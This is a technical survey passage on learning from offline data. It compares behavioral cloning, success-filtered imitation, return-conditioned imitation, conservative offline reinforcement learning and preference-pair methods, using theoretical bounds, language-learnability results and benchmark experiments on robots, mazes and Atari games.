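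Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that more data does not always fix the first mistake. For any log size of at least 500 records, there is a problem with $C^*$ no higher than 1.1 in which choosing the best-scoring action loses a fixed amount on average. The loss from copying the most common action shrinks exponentially as the log grows. At $C^*=1.11$, it is below 0.0001 after 20 records.

Copying the most common action works only if $C^*$ is below 2, so that the best action makes up more than half of the data. If the robot took a bad road on 700 trips and the best road on 300, $C^*$ is 3.3 and the most common action is wrong however long the log grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore analyze a pessimistic rule, which subtracts a penalty from each action's average score:

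$$\hat r(a)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|A|/\delta)}{2\,n(a)}}$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the average score of action $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of times it appears in the log, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $\delta$ is a small number, set to one divided by the size of the log. In the first log, a side road with one perfect trip gets $1-2.47=-1.47$ and the main road gets $0.5-0.08=0.42$, so the rule correctly picks the main road. In the second log, if the two roads average 0.5 and 0.25, the best road gets 0.38 and the bad one gets 0.17, so the rule again picks correctly.

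With $N$ records, the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can do much better when $C^*$ is 2 or more. When $C^*$ is below 2, the pessimistic rule learns more slowly than copying, and no single penalty setting is best in both ranges. This drawback disappears when there are at least two situations to learn about.

### Many decisions

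Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare cloning with a pessimistic method in tasks with a horizon of $H$ decisions. They assume that no episode earns more than 1 in total, as when a robot either completes its task or fails. The data consist of $N$ recorded moves, and there are $|S|$ possible situations. Cloning takes each action as often as the data do, and acts at random in situations that the data lack. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, as in all the bounds of Kumar and colleagues below, its expected shortfall from the best policy is at most

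$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}$$

The term with $C^*$ is the performance lost by copying poor actions, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. The other term comes from situations that never appear in the data.

The pessimistic method, which they call conservative offline reinforcement learning, estimates a *Q-value* for each action in each situation. This is the total reward that the policy can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterward. The method repeats the following update until the estimates settle:

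$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow \hat r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')$$

The average reward $\hat r$ and the frequencies $\hat P$ of each next situation $s'$ come from the data. The penalty $b$ is large for actions that the data contain rarely, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. In each situation, the policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. Failures shape this policy, because moves that led nowhere lower the estimates for those moves. The method's shortfall is at most

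$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

For a task with 50 situations and a horizon of 20, the two bounds are:

| Recorded moves | $C^*$ | Cloning | Conservative offline method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 5.01 | 0.14 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.5 | 5.0001 | 0.012 |

The best possible reward is 1, so a bound of 5 guarantees nothing. The bound doesn't prove that cloning fails, but cloning can fail in a simple case with 20 doors in a row and one right action at each. The data in this example cover all the doors equally and contain the right action two thirds of the time, so $C^*$ is 1.5. A perfect clone also gets each door right two thirds of the time, so it passes all 20 in about 0.03 percent of its attempts. With 100,000 moves, the offline method has the smaller bound once $C^*$ passes about 1.01, which happens when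 roughly one recorded action in a hundred is a mistake.

On pure expert data the order reverses. Kumar and colleagues prove that when $C^*=1$, every learning method has a shortfall of at least order $|S|H/N$ on some task. Cloning already achieves this rate, so no method can beat it in the worst case. The whole loss comes from situations missing from the expert data, and the recorded rewards contain no information about those. The offline method's larger number in the table is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the method is worse.

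Recordings of an expert can still have a $C^*$ above 1. If a robot starts from different positions than the expert did, the best policy visits some situations more often than they appear in the data, even if every recorded action was right.

### Critical states, noise and filtering

In many tasks, only a few decisions matter much. A robot can cross an open floor by many routes, but it has to move precisely through a narrow doorway. Kumar and colleagues call situations like the doorway *critical states*. In a non-critical state, a large set of actions have Q-values within a small margin of the best one, and the rest are clearly worse. Rewards help a learner find a good-enough action in these non-critical states, and its chance of picking a bad one falls exponentially as the dataset grows. Cloning doesn't use the rewards, and its error falls only in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the size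 of the dataset.

They conclude from this that an offline method can do at least as well as cloning on near-expert data if every policy spends at most $1/H$ of its time in critical states. However, the proof assumes that the data contain every action in every situation several times and that $C^*$ is at most $1+1/N$. The limit on $C^*$ means that the entire dataset contains, on average, less than one mistaken move. The two assumptions can hardly both be true, so the result explains how rewards could help with expert data but doesn't guarantee that they do.

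Poor recordings may also contain something that expert ones lack. An expert driver rarely drifts toward the edge of the road, so the expert's recordings hardly show how to get back. Kumar and colleagues argue that an offline method can learn more from a noisy expert than cloning learns from an equal amount of perfect data. Their condition is that any situation and action with a share of at least $b/H$ under the best policy has a share of at least $b$ in the data. The shortfall is then at most

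$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}}+\frac{H}{bN}+\sqrt b+\frac{C^*|S|}{N}$$

They set $b$ to about $\sqrt H/N$, which makes the bound grow with $\sqrt H$, whereas cloning's bound grows with $H$. At that value, the term $H/(bN)$ is $\sqrt H$, so for a horizon of 100 the bound is above 10, even though no policy can lose more than 1 in this task. The result therefore compares two growth rates but doesn't guarantee anything about the policy.

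A larger $b$ doesn't fix the comparison with cloning. The derivation in the paper's appendix has another term, $|S|b$, which the stated result omits. The total can be lower than cloning's $|S|H/N$ on expert data only if $b$ is below $H/N$, which makes $H/(bN)$ greater than 1. So the bound is never both informative and better than the one for cloning. Noisy data may still be better in practice, but the support for this comes from the paper's tests on robot arms and Atari games, not from the bound.

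Filtering improves cloning by lowering $C^*$, but it also shrinks the dataset. If the best tenth of the 100,000 moves with $C^*=1.5$ have a $C^*$ of 1.02, cloning that tenth has a bound of $0.2+0.1=0.3$, compared with 5.01 for cloning everything and 0.14 for the offline method. A stricter filter that keeps 1 percent leaves only 1,000 moves, and the term for missing situations alone reaches 1. If the data already came from an expert, keeping a tenth of it simply raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.1.

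### Judging whole episodes

A filter on total reward judges an episode as a whole. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyze this kind of filter together with a close relative, return-conditioned imitation, which Decision Transformer uses. The trainer gives the model each situation along with the total reward that the episode went on to earn, and the model learns to predict the recorded action. Afterward, the trainer asks for a high total. Failed episodes stay in the training data as examples of how to earn a low total, but no action gets a negative weight. With unlimited data the resulting policy is

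$$\pi(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that made the recordings, $g$ is the requested total, and $P$ is the probability of earning that total under $\beta$. If the only possible totals are 0 and 1, asking for 1 gives the same policy as cloning the successes.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal if each action has a fixed outcome, the trainer asks for the best total achievable from each starting point, and that total occurs in the data. If outcomes can differ from the expected ones with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, the shortfall is at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha+3)H^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest share, across starting points, of recorded episodes that earn the requested total.

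The division by $\alpha$ reflects that lucky successes, which also made imitation worse in the lever example, reduce its performance more when successes are rare. Suppose a good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only a tenth of the data, and a bad action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the rest. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so imitating them gives an average reward of 0.5, while always choosing the good action would give 0.9.

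Coverage can also fail when actions have no random outcomes. In another example from the same paper, the first move leads to one of two branches. In the better branch, a certain action earns 1 each time, but the recorded policy takes it only one time in ten. In the poorer branch, the matching action earns 0.5, and the recorded policy takes it half the time. Earning a total of 3 takes three such actions in a row in the better branch, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or six in the poorer branch, with a probability of 1 in 64. Among episodes that earn 3, the poorer branch is therefore about 16 times as common, and a model that imitates them learns to choose it. The model can learn to choose the better branch only from episodes with totals above $H/2$, where $H$ is the horizon, and at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$ earns that much. For a horizon of 20, that is one in ten billion. A method that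 learns from single moves, like the Q-value update, needs only enough examples of each move.

### Stitching

A maze might have two entrances, A and C. From A, one corridor goes to a dead end and another to a junction, B. A left turn at B leads to a second dead end, and a right turn to the exit. In the data, 100 walks start at A. Half take the dead-end corridor, and the other half reach B and turn left. Another 100 walks start at C, reach B, turn right and leave the maze.

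No recorded walk goes from A to the exit. A filter keeps the walks from C, so a clone trained on them has no example of what to do at A. Return-conditioned imitation also trains on walks from A, but all of them earned nothing. The Q-value update finds the route because it gives the right turn at B a value of 1, which makes the corridor from A to B valuable too. Joining parts of different recordings into a path that none of them contains is called *stitching*.

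The failed walks help here because their first half was good and the learner can credit it separately. Pushing down whole failed walks would have made the learner less likely to take the corridor it needs. In this case, a filter on whole episodes lacks a way to credit parts of an episode more than it lacks negative weights.

A compromise between filtering and full offline reinforcement learning is to give every recorded action a positive weight, which is larger the better the action is than the recorded policy's average. Kumar and colleagues prove that when the recordings are poor, repeating this step can do much better than taking it once. In the maze, suppose the dead end next to A held a prize of 0.3, and only one walker in ten turned right at B. The corridor to B is worth 0.1 based on what the walkers did next, so the first round favors the prize. But that round also makes right turns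 at B more common, so the corridor's estimated value rises in later rounds, which can reverse the choice.

Running new trials can also solve this problem. If the clone of the successful walks starts at A and guesses which corridor to take, it goes to B half the time, turns right there and reaches the exit. Filtering the new walks for success and cloning again gives a policy that always succeeds. Iterated filtered imitation can therefore discover a path that joins parts of earlier walks, provided the trainer can run new trials and the clone succeeds often enough. With ten unfamiliar junctions in a row and two corridors to choose from at each, the clone would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

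### What carries over to text

A language model's situation before each token is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Once two answers differ by a word, they never share a situation again, even if both later reach the same equation, so the junction in the maze has no exact counterpart. Given a fixed set of scored answers, a method that treats each partial answer as a separate situation can at best reproduce the best complete answer in the set, which best-of-N also finds.

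Neural networks generalize across texts. A model trained on one answer that reaches an equation and another that continues from it may combine the two, which would be stitching in a looser sense. The theorems about tables of situations don't cover this, and a model could do it under either kind of training.

Text generation meets the other conditions for imitating successes unusually well. Adding a token to a given text always produces the same new text, a program that checks answers gives the same result for the same answer, and the highest possible total reward is the reward for a correct answer. The remaining condition is coverage. If we treat a whole answer as one action and compare the base model with a policy that gives only the base model's correct answers, in the same relative proportions, the coverage coefficient is one divided by the base model's success rate. It is about 3.3 for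 a model that is right 30 percent of the time and 100 for one that is right 1 percent of the time.

The success rate can shrink exponentially with the length of a solution. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one complete answer in 1,024 is right. A trainer who could check each step and retry the wrong ones would need about 20 attempts at single steps to get a right answer. Checking each step requires a way to judge unfinished work, which is often harder to build than a check of the final answer.

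The bounds of Kumar and colleagues have no force for text, because they contain the number of situations. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows almost $10^{47}$ different texts of ten tokens. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a bound that depends instead on the number of candidate policies, $|\Pi|$. When a learner clones $n$ complete demonstrations by an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, its shortfall from the expert is at most

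$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $R$ is the highest possible total reward. For a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations, a reward of at most 1 and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.014. It stays the same whether the task takes 20 decisions or 20,000.

Earlier theory had suggested that cloning gets worse as tasks get longer, because a small mistake takes the learner into unfamiliar situations where it makes more mistakes. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, the standard SFT loss avoids this because it fits the probability of the entire demonstration, which limits the chance that the clone departs from the expert at any step. A longer demonstration also contains more examples of the same rule, so the error per decision falls enough to offset the extra steps. The theorem assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's. For the error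 bound not to depend on task length, the same parameters must also serve every step, as in a transformer, rather than each step having its own rule.

This result differs from Kumar and colleagues' partly because they count single moves, while Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. If each demonstration has $H$ moves, Kumar and colleagues' $|S|H/N$ equals $|S|$ divided by the number of demonstrations, so the horizon drops out there too.

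Foster and colleagues also analyze experts whose actions are partly random. The error of cloning then shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and this slower term in the bound depends on how much the expert's total reward varies. In filtered imitation, the "expert" is the base model restricted to its right answers. These all earn the same reward, so the slower term is zero and the error again shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n$.

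The condition that the expert is among the candidates is harder to meet. According to the formula for return-conditioned imitation, the restricted model weights each token by the chance that the base model would finish correctly after it. A network must be able to compute that chance, at least implicitly, to copy the restricted model exactly. If it can't, filtered imitation falls short of its target even with unlimited correct answers.

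### Coverage for preference pairs

Training on preference pairs needs a different kind of coverage. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need *global coverage* to be sure of reaching the best policy, while *local coverage* is enough for reinforcement learning against a reward model on fresh samples. Global coverage means that the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ stays below some constant for every policy and every response. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given reverse KL divergence of the reference model. This divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's own outputs. The proofs are for a setting where each response is a single action and the pairs come from the reference model.

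A case with three responses shows why. Suppose the reference model gives responses $a$ and $b$ about equally often and $c$ once in a million times, and the pairs contain only $a$ and $b$. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for $a$ and $b$, so a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.02 and 0.01, which leaves 0.97 for $c$. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two policies, and $c$ may be a terrible response. An online method samples from its own policy and uses those samples to measure the distance from the reference model. The distance is about 0.06 for the first policy and 13 for the second, so even a mild penalty on it strongly discourages the policy from favoring $c$.

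Global coverage is unattainable for long texts. If the allowed policies include one that always gives the reference model's least likely response, the constant must be at least one divided by that response's probability, and so larger than the number of possible texts. Local coverage is a weaker requirement, but Song and colleagues note that its constant can also grow exponentially with the permitted distance, and their guarantee for the online method is useful only when that constant stays moderate.

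This result is consistent with Swamy and colleagues' proof that the online and offline routes can be equivalent, because the proof assumes reward models that match the possible policies one for one. Under that assumption, a reward model could be as wrong about $c$ as DPO's policy is. In practice, much of the protection may come from the fresh samples alone. Song and colleagues tested a hybrid that keeps DPO's loss on the old pairs and adds a penalty for distance from the reference model, measured on new samples that need no labels. The hybrid produced better summaries than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model.

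Imitating the chosen responses avoids this gap, even without fresh samples. The imitation loss is lowest when the chosen responses have all the probability, so it penalizes a policy that gives $c$ a probability of 0.97.

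## What learning theory says positive examples leave undetermined

The theory of offline data mostly concerns how many good examples a learner needs. But even an unlimited supply of good examples can be insufficient to determine which outputs are bad. E. Mark Gold gave this problem its standard form in 1967. He started from the psycholinguistic claim that infants learn grammar from correct sentences alone, which *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes as now contentious.

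### Identifying a language from its members

In this theory a *language* is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the right answers to a problem. The learner is given a collection of possible languages, one of which is the target. It then receives an endless stream of the target's members, in any order, with every member appearing at least once. After each example it names a language. If from some point on it always names the target, it has *identified* the target *in the limit*, though it may never detect that it has reached that point. A collection is *identifiable* if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever the order of the stream.

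Suppose the strings are whole numbers, and the target language contains either every number or every number but one. No learner can identify this collection. A teacher can start by showing the learner 2, 3, 4 and so on. The learner must eventually name "all but 1", because that may be the target. If this happens when the stream reaches 50, the teacher then shows 1 and goes on with 52, 53 and so on, leaving out 51, until the learner names "all but 51". Then the teacher shows 51 and leaves out some later number. If this goes on forever, the stream contains every number, so the target is "every number", but the learner keeps naming other languages. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a version of this collection in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*.

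The problem disappears if the stream contains all numbers, each labeled as a member or non-member. The learner names "every number" until it sees a non-member, and then names the language that lacks that number.

Gold proved that labels are enough for any *countable* collection, meaning one whose languages fit in a possibly endless numbered list. The learner names the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong language disagrees with the target about some string, and the stream eventually shows that string with its label. Only finitely many languages come before the target on the list, so the learner eventually reaches the target and stays there. Without labels, the learner can still rule out a language that lacks some member of the target, but it can't rule out one that contains the whole target and more, because every example fits that language too.

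In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success without labels. Every language $L$ in the collection needs a finite *tell-tale set* $T_L\subseteq L$ such that no language $L'$ in the collection satisfies

$$T_L\subseteq L'\subsetneq L$$

After seeing all of $T_L$, the learner can name $L$ without the risk that the target is a smaller language inside it. In the example, "every number" has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of numbers is also contained in a language that lacks some other number. The collection "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2", "multiples of 3" and so on does meet the condition. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale set for the multiples of 6, and a learner can succeed by naming the multiples of the greatest common divisor of its examples.

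Many natural collections of languages cannot be identified from positive examples alone. As *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) recounts, Gold showed that no learner can identify a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Drawing the examples at random doesn't help. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) strengthens an older result of Angluin's about this case. If a collection is not identifiable, then for any learner there is a target language and a distribution of examples on which the learner has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong infinitely often.

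### Detecting errors and covering every right answer

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. The target language is the set of true statements. A detector receives a stream of true statements and can check whether a given model is able to produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model produces falsehoods.

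They prove that such a detector exists exactly when the collection of possible truths is identifiable. A learner that identifies the truth can check the model's statements against it. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify the truth by going through the candidate languages and treating each as a model's output. The stream eventually rules out candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector eventually flags those that contain a false one, so the first candidate to pass both tests is the target.

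Detection from true statements alone is therefore impossible for most collections. (The paper wrongly gives the multiples of each number as an example, but that collection is identifiable.) With labelled false statements, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it receives a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce. It does not use the true statements. However, the guarantee requires every false statement to appear eventually in the stream, and no team of labellers could supply them all.

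Karbasi and colleagues take their result as support for training with human feedback. It does support using negative labels to judge a model, but producing good output is an easier task. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, a learner given only positive examples can eventually produce only new members of the target. In the example with whole numbers, it can name the number after the largest one it has seen. If the target lacks some number, the examples eventually pass it, and from then on the learner makes no mistakes, even though it never finds out whether a number is missing.

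A generator that avoids invalid outputs may be unable to produce some valid ones. Kalavasis and colleagues say that a generator has *breadth* if, as examples accumulate, its possible outputs come to include every member of the target that it has not yet seen. They prove that if a collection is not identifiable, a generator can't have breadth and also avoid invalid outputs. Their proof covers any program that writes one token at a time, as language models do. In the whole-number example, the possible outputs of a generator with both properties would reveal which number was missing, and so identify the target. A generator that also gets labelled non-members can have both properties for every countable collection, because it can first identify the target and then generate all of it.

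The loss of breadth need not be large. If the generator in the example may output any number above the largest one it has seen, it misses only finitely many valid numbers at any time. Kalavasis and colleagues show that even this near-complete breadth is impossible for a generator whose set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing. That result doesn't apply to the example, where the set keeps changing as larger numbers appear. They also report that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei stops making errors and still covers a substantial fraction of the target. So the theorem rules out perfect coverage from positive examples, but it doesn't imply that a model trained on them must collapse to a few safe answers.

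### Learning to answer from correct demonstrations

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to SFT. Each question may have many right answers, the training data show one of them, and the learner needs to produce any one of them. The rule that determines which answers are right belongs to a known finite set $\mathcal{R}$, but the learner isn't told which rule it is. Foster and colleagues' bound on cloning assumes that the demonstrator is one of a limited number of candidate policies. That is a stronger assumption when the demonstrations are always right, because a single rule allows countless ways of choosing among the right answers.

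Maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, can fail in this setting. In one of their examples there is a single question with 20 possible answers and two possible rules:

| Answers | Right under rule A | Right under rule B (the true rule) |
|---|---|---|
| $y^*$ | Yes | Yes |
| $a_1,\dots,a_9$ | Yes | No |
| $b_1,\dots,b_{10}$ | No | Yes |

The demonstrator always gives $y^*$. The trainer chooses between two policies, each of which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that one rule calls right. Policy A gives $y^*$ a probability of 1/10, and policy B gives it 1/11. After $m$ demonstrations, the likelihood ratio is

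$$\frac{(1/10)^m}{(1/11)^m}=1.1^m$$

in favor of policy A. More data make the mistake worse, and after 50 demonstrations the ratio is about 117. Policy A gives the right answer $y^*$ a tenth of the time and one of the wrong answers $a_1,\dots,a_9$ otherwise, so its accuracy is 1/10, although every demonstration was right. With longer lists of answers, the accuracy can be as close to zero as we like.

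One answer labelled wrong is enough to fix this. Every wrong answer is one of the $a$'s, which count as right under rule A, so the label rules out A and leaves the trainer with policy B, which is always right. Such an answer is easy to find, because nine in ten samples from policy A are wrong.

Filtered imitation doesn't fix the problem. If the trainer samples from policy A and keeps the right answers, only copies of $y^*$ survive. These look just like the original demonstrations, so training on them produces policy A again, however often the trainer repeats the process. The rejected samples contain the missing information. A more varied set of successes would also work, since a single approved $b$ would rule out policy A, which never produces $b$. For the same reason, filtering samples from policy A can't supply that example.

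The failure also depends on restricting the trainer to two policies. A more flexible model would learn to say $y^*$ every time and would always be right. Joshi and colleagues have another example for flexible models, in which the possible answers are 0 and 1, and either 0 is the only right answer to every question or both answers are always right. If every demonstration is 0, a flexible model learns to answer 0 on the questions it has seen, but it could answer 1 to every new question and have the same training loss. This proves that likelihood alone doesn't guarantee generalization, although a real network trained only on zeros would almost certainly answer 0 to new questions too.

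A learner can also repair the counterexample without any labelled failures, if it stops trying to match the demonstrator's distribution. It can give the answer that the most remaining rules call right, which is $y^*$, and be right every time. In general this majority vote can make almost as many mistakes as there are rules. Joshi and colleagues reduce the number to a logarithm with weighted votes. Every rule starts with weight 1, and for each question the learner does the following:

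1. It gives the answer with the largest total weight of rules that call it right.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and sets the weight of every rule that calls that answer wrong to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's own.

Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was right. The total weight never grows, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so the weight that step 3 adds is no more than the weight that step 2 removes. The true rule never loses weight, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is therefore $2^M$, which can't exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$, and so

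$$M\le\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$$

With a million possible rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. For questions drawn at random, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy also grows with the logarithm of $|\mathcal{R}|$. With a million rules and 10,000 correct demonstrations, the error rate is below 4 percent with 95 percent confidence.

This shows that correct demonstrations can be enough, but the method relies on a list of the possible rules. Each rule specifies wrong answers as well as right ones, so the list provides some of the information that labelled failures would. The method is also far from practical. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the rules as all the reward models that one network could represent. A network with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ settings, so the bound would require hundreds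 of billions of demonstrations, and a direct implementation would have to store a weight for every setting.

Positive examples are much less informative when the demonstrator is imperfect. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that a learner that gives one answer can need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations to come within $\varepsilon$ of an arbitrary demonstrator's average reward. If the learner may give two answers and counts as right when either is, the order falls to $1/\varepsilon$. In the paper's illustration, exactly one of two answers is right, and the demonstrator favors it only slightly. If the demonstrator is right 52 percent of the time, a learner needs about 1,700 demonstrations to pick the right answer with 95 percent confidence. A learner that can give both answers needs none, and a trainer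 with a verifier could identify the right answer by checking one of them.

### From the theorems to training

The impossibility results apply most directly to SFT on human demonstrations, where nobody has recorded any failures. When a trainer instead filters a model's own samples, the verifier has already labelled the failures, and the trainer chooses to discard them.

As in the lever example, the approved samples contain some information about failures, because the trainer knows how often the base model gives each answer. Suppose the model gives an answer 10 percent of the time. If that answer were right, it would make up at least 10 percent of the approved samples, and the chance of it missing from 100 of them would be at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Its absence is therefore strong evidence that it is wrong, and SFT on the approved samples will make it rarer. If the model gives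 an answer only once in a million times, its absence is almost no evidence that it is wrong. A rejected sample would show that this one answer is wrong, but the label is useful mainly if the model generalizes from it to other rare mistakes.

A verifier also lets the trainer check outputs that the model generates. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) proves that for some collections, a learner can't generate from positive examples alone but can with queries about whether a string belongs to the target. These collections must be uncountable, given Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem. However, *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection that a learner can identify from positive examples but for which it can't certify its output, even with such queries.

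Negative information has to come with a label to have this effect. Li and colleagues study pairs in which exactly one item belongs to the target, but the learner isn't told which. Suppose the target is either the even numbers or the odd numbers. One positive example shows which it is, but the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on fit both possibilities, however many the learner sees. Unlabelled pairs can still be better than positive examples when the data contain errors. If the target is known to lack exactly one number, a single false example can make it impossible to find out which. With pairs, the missing number appears in every pair except the faulty ones, so the learner can find it by counting. The pairs used in DPO are labelled, but "better" and "worse" are weaker labels than "right" and "wrong", since both answers in a pair may be right or both wrong.

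These theorems are about what the data determine under worst-case assumptions, often with unlimited time. They don't show that lowering the probability of failed answers is a good way to use the labels. Gold's learner uses a non-member to eliminate hypotheses, whereas a gradient step on a failed answer changes a network's parameters, which may affect many other answers.

How much a trainer loses by discarding failures also depends on the model's task. A model that solves math problems needs to produce only one right answer to each, so it doesn't have to learn the full boundary between right and wrong answers. Where checking is easier than generating, a separate verifier may already supply that boundary. A model that has to recognize errors in other people's proofs, or produce every valid solution and no invalid ones, must itself learn much more of the boundary, and correct examples alone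 may never determine it.

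## Tests on robot, navigation and game benchmarks

Robotics researchers can test these predictions directly by training several learners on one fixed set of recordings and counting how often each completes the task in a simulator. Much of this work uses two public collections of simulated recordings. D4RL covers walking robots, robot hands and mazes, and Robomimic covers robot arms. Each recording's source is known (an expert, a half-trained policy, or a person steering the arm remotely), so researchers can choose the quality of the data.

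The tests compare plain cloning, top-fraction cloning, full offline reinforcement learning with Q-values, and *one-step improvement*, which weights the recorded actions by how good they were, but only once. The usual choice for full offline reinforcement learning is *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which lowers the value estimates for actions that do not appear in the recordings.

### Noisy recordings against expert ones

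Kumar and colleagues began with 10-by-10 grids in which the learner must reach a goal without stepping into lava. One grid has a single critical state, one has three, and in the last every state is critical. Cloning did best when the recordings came from the optimal policy. Offline reinforcement learning did much better than cloning when the recordings started from different squares than the test or included random moves. With different starting squares, one-step improvement scored between the two.

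Kumar and colleagues' robot-arm tasks are closer to practice. The arm has to clear whatever blocks a drawer, open the drawer and grasp the object inside. For the expert data, they ran a nearly perfect script and discarded its few failures, leaving 5,000 successful episodes. For the noisy data, they ran a noisier version of the script for another 5,000 episodes and kept the failures. This version opened and closed drawers successfully only 40 to 50 percent of the time. The table shows the success rates of the trained policies.

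| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object first | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The expert data are in effect already filtered for success, so the clone's 14.5 percent is a poor result for filtered imitation. But most of the gain in that row comes from changing the data. Switching from cloning to tuned CQL on the same recordings adds 9 points, and switching to the noisy recordings adds another 62. Kumar and colleagues didn't clone the successful episodes from the noisy set. In those episodes the arm probably drifts off course and recovers, which it rarely does in the expert ones, so cloning them might have captured part of the gain. The experiment shows that varied data help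 CQL a great deal, but it doesn't separate the value of the failures from that of more varied successes.

Results on Atari games were similar. The expert data were a million moves from the end of a game-playing agent's training, and the noisy data replaced half of those with moves from the beginning. Averaged over seven games, the normalized scores were 76 for cloning the expert data, 92 for tuned CQL on the same data and 109 for CQL on the noisy data. One-step improvement scored only 55 on the noisy data, even though Kumar and colleagues tuned it with live games. It did slightly better than CQL on Pong and Q*bert, and far worse on Asterix and Seaquest. Kumar and colleagues attribute CQL's lead to stitching, which these games give many chances to do.

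Cloning was competitive with CQL on several other tasks. When a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a target in a medium-sized maze, cloning expert data succeeded 53 percent of the time and tuned CQL 56 percent. With recordings from varied starting points, the figures were 55 and 67 percent. In a large maze, cloning succeeded 5 percent of the time and CQL never did. On human recordings of a robot hand, CQL was better at hammering a nail (78 against 71 percent), cloning was better at opening a door (86 against 79), and the two were about equal at twirling a pen.

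### How many good episodes the recordings contain

Unlike Kumar and colleagues, *Decision Transformer* tested top-fraction cloning, using D4RL's walking robots. The "medium" recordings come from a single policy about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" recordings come from everything an agent did while learning to reach that level, so their quality varies much more. The scores below are averages over three robots, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

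| Recordings | Cloning all | Cloning the top 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 61.4 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| Medium-replay | 22.9 | 60.6 | 40.5 |

The filter makes almost no difference on the medium data, where the best episodes are little better than the rest. On the mixed data it more than doubles the score, bringing it 20 points above CQL's. Stitching probably matters less here than in a maze, because a walking robot repeats the same few movements throughout an episode, so one good episode contains most of what the policy needs.

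A filter can also leave too little data. *Decision Transformer* tested four Atari games using 500,000 recorded moves, 1 percent of the original collection. Cloning the top tenth of that data scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, while cloning all of it scored 138.9 and 85.2. CQL scored higher still, at 211.1 and 111.9. A network that learns from screen images apparently needs the mediocre episodes to learn to interpret those images, even if it shouldn't copy all of the moves in them.

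If most of the recordings are already good, there is little to filter out. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports tests on a physical robot arm. In three of the four tasks, about 90 percent of the recorded episodes completed the task well. On all three, cloning the best 90 percent scored slightly below cloning everything. On the fourth task, picking up and placing an object, only half of the recordings were good. Cloning that half scored 0.72, against 0.82 for the full set, a difference well within the spread of the results.

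### When the reward arrives

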